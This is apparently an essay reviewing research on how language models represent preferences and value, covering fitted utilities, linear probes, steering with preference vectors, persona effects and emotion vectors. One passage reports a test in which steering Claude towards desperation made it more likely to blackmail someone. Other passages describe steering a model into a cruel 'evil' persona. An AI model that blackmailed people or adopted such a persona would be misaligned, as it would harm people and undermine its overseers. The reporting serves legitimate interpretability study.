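A single utility function also requires preferences that don't depend on context. Mazeika and colleagues tested their fitted utilities on new pairs, but the pairs came from the same 500 outcomes, and the same assistant answered the same kind of question. A 92% success rate on those pairs is compatible with a quite different ranking in other contexts.

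They tested whether superficial changes mattered by repeating the questions for GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages, with typing errors, with new wording and labels, and in the middle of long software tasks. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. This is good evidence that the preferences are not an accident of phrasing, but it is hard to reconcile with Khan and colleagues' results. The findings may differ because the 500 outcomes include many easy comparisons, such as a large sum of money against a small one, while survey questions about culture involve closer choices.

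None of those changes gave the model a different character to play, but in another experiment Mazeika and colleagues prompted a model to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One set of weights can evidently produce very different utility functions, each presumably about as coherent as the politician's own preferences.

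A defender can reply that an actor who plays Trump keeps his own preferences, so we should look at how the model chooses when nobody has given it a part. This is a fair point about chat models, and the default assistant's utility function would be worth knowing because most users deal with the default assistant. But we can learn an actor's own preferences from his life offstage, while the default assistant is itself a character that post-training reinforced. Lu and colleagues found that some conversations, such as emotional ones, cause models to drift away from that character. A base model has no default character, so the reply doesn't apply to it.

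One could also defend the claim that the model has a single utility function by making context an input to that function, so that tea has one utility when the model answers as Ann and another when it answers as Ben. Such a function always exists, but it can't predict anything about a persona that nobody has measured. To support a version of the claim that does make predictions, researchers would have to fit the function to the model's answers as one character and then use it, unchanged, to predict the trade-offs the model makes as another.

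## Preference signals found inside language models

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices, then trained linear probes to estimate those utilities from the models' activations as the models read each outcome. The probes estimated the mean and variance of each outcome's utility, and in larger models they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers liken this to findings in other species, citing the 2014 experiment on dopamine neurons and marginal utility. They don't report steering the models along the probes' directions, so their evidence stops at the third step of the neuroeconomists' procedure.

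Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues went on to the fourth step in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, the closest counterpart so far to the search for value in the brain.

### From choices to a probe

Gilg and colleagues studied two chat models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's much larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks from public sources, including real users' requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set one value against another. The models chose between pairs of tasks and carried out the ones they picked, which is a little closer to a monkey's situation than answering questions about hypothetical outcomes.

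The researchers put each pair in a random order and fitted a utility to every task. They then showed the model each task by itself and recorded its activations at the token that closes the user's message. The probe estimates a task's utility as a weighted sum of these activations:

estimated utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each x is an activation, each w is a weight that the probe learns, and b is a constant. Gilg and colleagues call the list of weights the preference vector. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to choose its settings, and tested it on the last 1,000, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. For each of 14 topics, they also trained the probe on the other 13 and tested it on that topic. The table gives the correlations between estimated and fitted utilities.

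| Model | New tasks, familiar topics | Topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The probe scores each task with no alternative on offer, so the score can't be the result of a comparison. In this respect it resembles the signal from Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's offer value cells. Hayden and Niv suspect that many value neurons' signals are the result of a comparison.

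### Content or worth

A probe could predict many of Gemma's choices just by recognising mathematics, if Gemma tends to choose it. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its content. The probes on both language models outperformed the encoder's probe, and the gap was larger on topics left out of training. The control is imperfect because the encoder's probe was trained on the same utilities and may also have picked up some evaluation.

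A better test is to change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same, much as satiety changes the value of a juice to a monkey. The researchers added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or its opposite. On tasks about the relevant subject, changes in the probe's scores correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. The correlation was still about 0.88 when the instructions conflicted, for example when a model told to love mathematics and find cheese tedious was given a mathematics problem about cheese.

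They also wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and changed one sentence so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a particular subject. Changing that sentence affected the probe's score for the matching task more than for any of the other 49 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The last of these tests used an "evil" persona, a character called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each on the same topic, and supplied an answer that complied with each request. On average, the probe scored the harmful exchanges 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones when Gemma played its usual assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played Kross. The text encoder's probe scored the harmful exchanges lower in both cases.

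This reversal happened only on Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe after the answer. When they read it after the request alone, or used Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse. The encoder's probe could also reverse, since an instruction to lie flipped its scores for true and false statements. The cheese and biography experiments seem to me stronger evidence that the probe tracks worth, because they worked on both models.

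### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding the preference vector to its activations at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, in both orders. At a steering strength of 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the sign, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect. They chose 6% after seeing the results, so these two figures slightly overstate the effect, but an effect this large hardly depends on the exact strength chosen.

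Neuroscientists cannot do this in monkeys, because an electrical current like the one Ballesta and colleagues used excites the neurons for both juices at once.

The project's first write-up reported a much smaller effect. Steering at 3% shifted choices by about 17 percentage points, even on pairs selected because Gemma was undecided between the options. That version used a probe from layer 31, which predicted utilities well. In later tests, steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26 and best at layer 23, while prediction was best at layer 32. The choice of layer probably explains most of the improvement. Hase and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between locating facts and editing them.

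Steering had almost no effect on Qwen's choices, even though Qwen's probe predicted better than Gemma's. In a pilot with ten pairs, the largest effect at any of six layers was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, and much stronger steering produced no clear trend. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Steering is known to be less effective on such models, which may fully explain the result.

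Removing the preference vector from Gemma's activations also made little difference. Gemma's choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, compared with 75% to 96% after removing a random direction. Gilg and colleagues think the computation is spread over many directions, so removing this one has little effect. Another possibility is that steering works through a normally inactive pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described.

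The vector isn't unique either. The researchers removed it, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process several times. On topics used in training, each new probe did nearly as well as the first. On topics left out of training, accuracy collapsed after the first removal, which suggests that the later probes relied on features of particular topics. But the second probe tracked the preferences of various personas about as well as the first (median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58). A monkey also has many neurons that carry value, and losing one would make little difference, so the vector's lack of uniqueness is less of a problem than it might sound.

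A further experiment suggests that Gemma represents the worth of each task separately from its choice. Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the prompt from one run into the other. This reversed Gemma's choice in 57% of cases. In a smaller follow-up, copying reversed the choice in 84% of cases with the original tasks and in 31% when both tasks in the receiving prompt were unrelated to those in the other run. These activations therefore seem to carry both the position of the chosen task and some information about which task it is. Copying them at a single layer worked best between layers 28 and 34, after the layers where steering on the tasks' own tokens has most effect. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it is consistent with Gemma first evaluating the options and then storing a choice, rather like the monkey's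 separate cells for offer value and chosen juice.

### Whose preferences the signal carries

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the signal follows a change of character. They gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, and fitted new utilities for each. They then used the probe they had trained on the assistant to predict each persona's utilities from Gemma's activations while it played that persona.

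Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that only repeated the assistant's preferences would predict Kross's slightly worse than chance. The predictions of the probe trained on the assistant had a correlation of +0.243 with Kross's utilities. If both sets of numbers are roughly bell-shaped, the probe would rank about 58% of random pairs correctly, compared with 45% for the assistant's own preferences. The probe is therefore a poor guide to what Kross wants, but it picks up something beyond what the assistant wants. The same was true of all 42 pairings in which the researchers trained a probe on one of the seven characters and tested it on another.

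Gemma may use the same machinery for valuing whichever character it is playing, and steering supports this. With the assistant's vector, the researchers moved the six personas' choices from about 5% to about 95% on average, and they could make Kross pick helpful tasks that his prompt told him to despise. If the vector were a signal for obeying the persona prompt, it should have pushed him towards harmful tasks wherever they applied it.

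On the other reading, the vector marks whatever the current persona favours. When Gemma answered open questions about itself as Kross, steering with the vector raised Kross's evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. The vector evidently doesn't represent a fixed trait such as kindness or cruelty.

The two readings are compatible, since shared machinery would mark harmful tasks as good while Gemma is playing a character who likes harm. But if the second reading is right, researchers may have found where Gemma represents an option as good without learning the model's goals, because which options it represents as good depends on the character it is playing.

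The probe could also reach the figure of 0.243 without detecting that harm has become attractive. Suppose the assistant likes tasks that are clear and harmless, while Kross likes tasks that are clear and harmful. If the evil prompt only weakens the probe's response to harm and leaves its response to clarity intact, the probe will still predict Kross's preferences better than the assistant's utilities do. Consistent with this, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not reverse at the end of the request, where the researchers measured transfer between personas. The steering results are harder to explain this way, so I think they are better evidence for shared machinery.

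Any sharing of the preference representation across personas is partial. Among the six personas, a probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, and only 0.43 with those of the persona it was meant to predict. Gilg and colleagues called the representation "largely shared across personas" in the abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* for the machine-learning conference ICML, but their later version states more cautiously that some preference information transfers.

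Transfer nearly vanished when a sadistic character was trained into Qwen's weights instead of described in a prompt. The assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's at +0.05, although each worked well on its own character. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning creates separate machinery, because the comparison with Gemma changes the model as well as the method. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe transferred to all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. It predicted one character's preferences at 0.25 even though they ran against the original model's (−0.14).

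Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that persist underneath every persona, which might exist if a single agent were playing them all. They tested whether the probes' errors leaned towards the assistant's preferences and found that they leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's. This is some evidence against the assistant being the hidden agent. The test is less informative about an agent with different preferences, because the researchers would have had nothing to compare the errors with.

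### Valence, truth and emotion

The preference probe was trained only on choices between tasks, but it also scored true statements higher than false ones. On Gemma, the two groups' averages were about 1.9 standard deviations apart. Nobody would expect this of a neuron that codes the value of juice. The probe may be tracking a very general sense of "good" that includes "correct".

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction of this kind without fitting utilities. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported 175 statements on subjects such as abortion, and identified the direction along which its activations varied most. This direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's support. Steering along the direction changed the model's opinions and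 its judgments of whether news headlines were positive. Directions found in the same way affected both tasks in all eight models they tested.

Lu and colleagues compare this axis to the common currency in the brain. But positions along it correlated at 0.964 with positions along an axis for good and bad words, and at 0.995 with positions along an axis for true and false claims about the order of the alphabet. They therefore call it the Valence-Assent Axis. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because true and false claims form two clusters, and any two directions that separate the clusters will give similar positions. Still, the axis seems closer to agreement than to value, since it tracks whether claims about alphabetical order are true.

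Their steering also can't show that the axis is a common scale for value. It changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". Adding the same value to both fruits shouldn't change a choice between them, so the lack of effect there isn't evidence against a common scale. Testing for one requires changing the value of each option separately, as Gilg and colleagues did.

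Other directions may mix several kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (2026) compares how models represent moral, economic and grammatical value, and reports that many models confuse them. A researcher who contrasts good and bad examples could easily find a direction that responds to all three.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes how Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about characters with 171 different emotions and extracted a vector for each emotion. The main axis along which the vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. When a user's message mentioned taking a painkiller, raising the dose from safe to dangerous shifted the model's activations along this axis.

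According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), steering with the emotion vectors changed Claude's preferences and its rate of misbehaviour, but the effects didn't follow a simple scale from bad to good. Steering with "desperate" made Claude more likely to blackmail someone in a test, while "happy" and "sad" both made it less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues did not steer along the pleasantness axis itself, and Williams sees little evidence that the axis makes Claude seek more or less of anything.

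Decoding an emotion is even weaker evidence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the story method with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers wherever it appears, and gets most of the same results. Word vectors can link a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife to desperation even if the word "desperate" never appears, because the story contains many words that tend to occur near that word. Similarly, *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that probes could perfectly distinguish pain from pleasure in a model's earliest layers, before the model had done much processing of the words.

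Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoid this problem by using identical text in every condition. A model first wrote several passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had it process the same text while they steered it with a pleasant or unpleasant vector during the passages about one zone. After switching the steering off, they asked the model to choose a zone. Only the activations that the model had stored while reading could therefore affect the choice.

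In five of seven models, stored pleasantness made the zone more attractive, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, even though the preference vector controls its choices almost completely. The pleasantness vector may not be the one that drives Gemma's choices, or Gemma may not carry such a signal forward from earlier text.

The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and it also changed the models' predictions of what a third person would choose. The models seem to have stored something like "this is a good zone" rather than "I felt good there". That is roughly the information needed to compare options, but it doesn't tie the value to the models in particular.

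Berg and Kaiser also followed one model, OLMo-2-32B, through its training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, remained small after training on example answers, and appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. A base model might fail such a test only because it can't follow the question, but this is less likely to explain the small effect in the intermediate version, which had already learned to answer. Some of the relevant information does exist earlier in training. In the first write-up of their project, Gilg and colleagues could predict the utilities of Gemma's chat version from the base model's activations, with a correlation of 0.63. The base model may represent which tasks an assistant would like without yet using that information to choose between them.

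### Directions that change during a conversation

What a direction represents may change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that separated factual answers from false ones. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot makes increasingly extravagant claims about chakras. Afterwards, the direction still separated factual from false answers to general science questions, but it had reversed for questions about chakras, where false answers scored as factual.

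The cause seems to be the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect, presumably because they didn't cast the model in a role. Larger versions of Gemma changed more than the smallest one.

The effect of steering could also reverse. A vector that pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" in an empty conversation pushed it towards "no" after the long conversation about chakras. The vector kept its usual effect after another long conversation, about consciousness, so a researcher can't tell in advance whether the effect will reverse.

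Lampinen and colleagues also saw an ethics direction reverse when they told the model it was "opposite day". A preference vector could presumably do the same, and a reversal would be harder to interpret. Facts about chakras stay the same during a conversation, so if their scores reverse, the representation must have changed, whereas a reversed preference score could also reflect a real change in preference. Suppose the probe's score for gardening tasks falls from +2 to −2 after twenty exchanges. If the model now avoids gardening, the probe is still working, but if it keeps choosing gardening, the vector no longer measures preference in that context. The only way to find out is to offer the model new choices at that point in the conversation.

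When a monkey's offer value cell adapts to a new range of juice, neuroscientists need to recalibrate, but more firing still means more value. In a language model, researchers may also need to check whether a stronger signal means more value or less.

### How the signals compare with value in the brain

Williams considers the preference vector the strongest evidence so far that a language model has something like a common currency at the moment of choice. That seems right for Gemma. The table compares the vector in both models with what neuroscientists have found.

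| Requirement for a value signal | Brain | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts choices between unlike options | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It follows a change in worth when the option stays the same | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Changing it changes choices | Yes, in monkeys | Yes | Hardly |
| Removing it disrupts choices | Results conflict | No | Untested |
| It is equal for options that are equally good | In some neurons | Untested | Untested |
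| It shows how much better one option is | Disputed | Untested | Untested |

The vector is derived from what a model chooses when it has an alternative, whereas the value neurons that Xu and colleagues reported track a model's chance of success. The fourth row is weaker evidence against the vector than it may seem, because people with frontal damage also still choose fairly consistently, and removing one direction out of thousands is a much smaller change than that damage.

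The fifth row would be easy to fill in. A researcher could find a mathematics problem and a short story that Gemma is indifferent between, then check whether the probe gives them the same score. A correlation of 0.867 doesn't guarantee equal scores, because it leaves about a quarter of the variation in utility unexplained, and the errors might all favour one kind of task.

For the last row, a researcher could use bundles, as Pastor-Bernier and colleagues did with juice. Williams describes a study by Ren and colleagues (2026) in which language models compared combinations of experiences, and the models' answers suggested a scale with meaningful distances. The researchers also predicted the models' reported preferences from their activations, but didn't steer along the directions they found. Nobody seems to have offered Gemma two tasks as a single option, measured how much it valued the pair,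 and checked whether the preference vector gives the same value.
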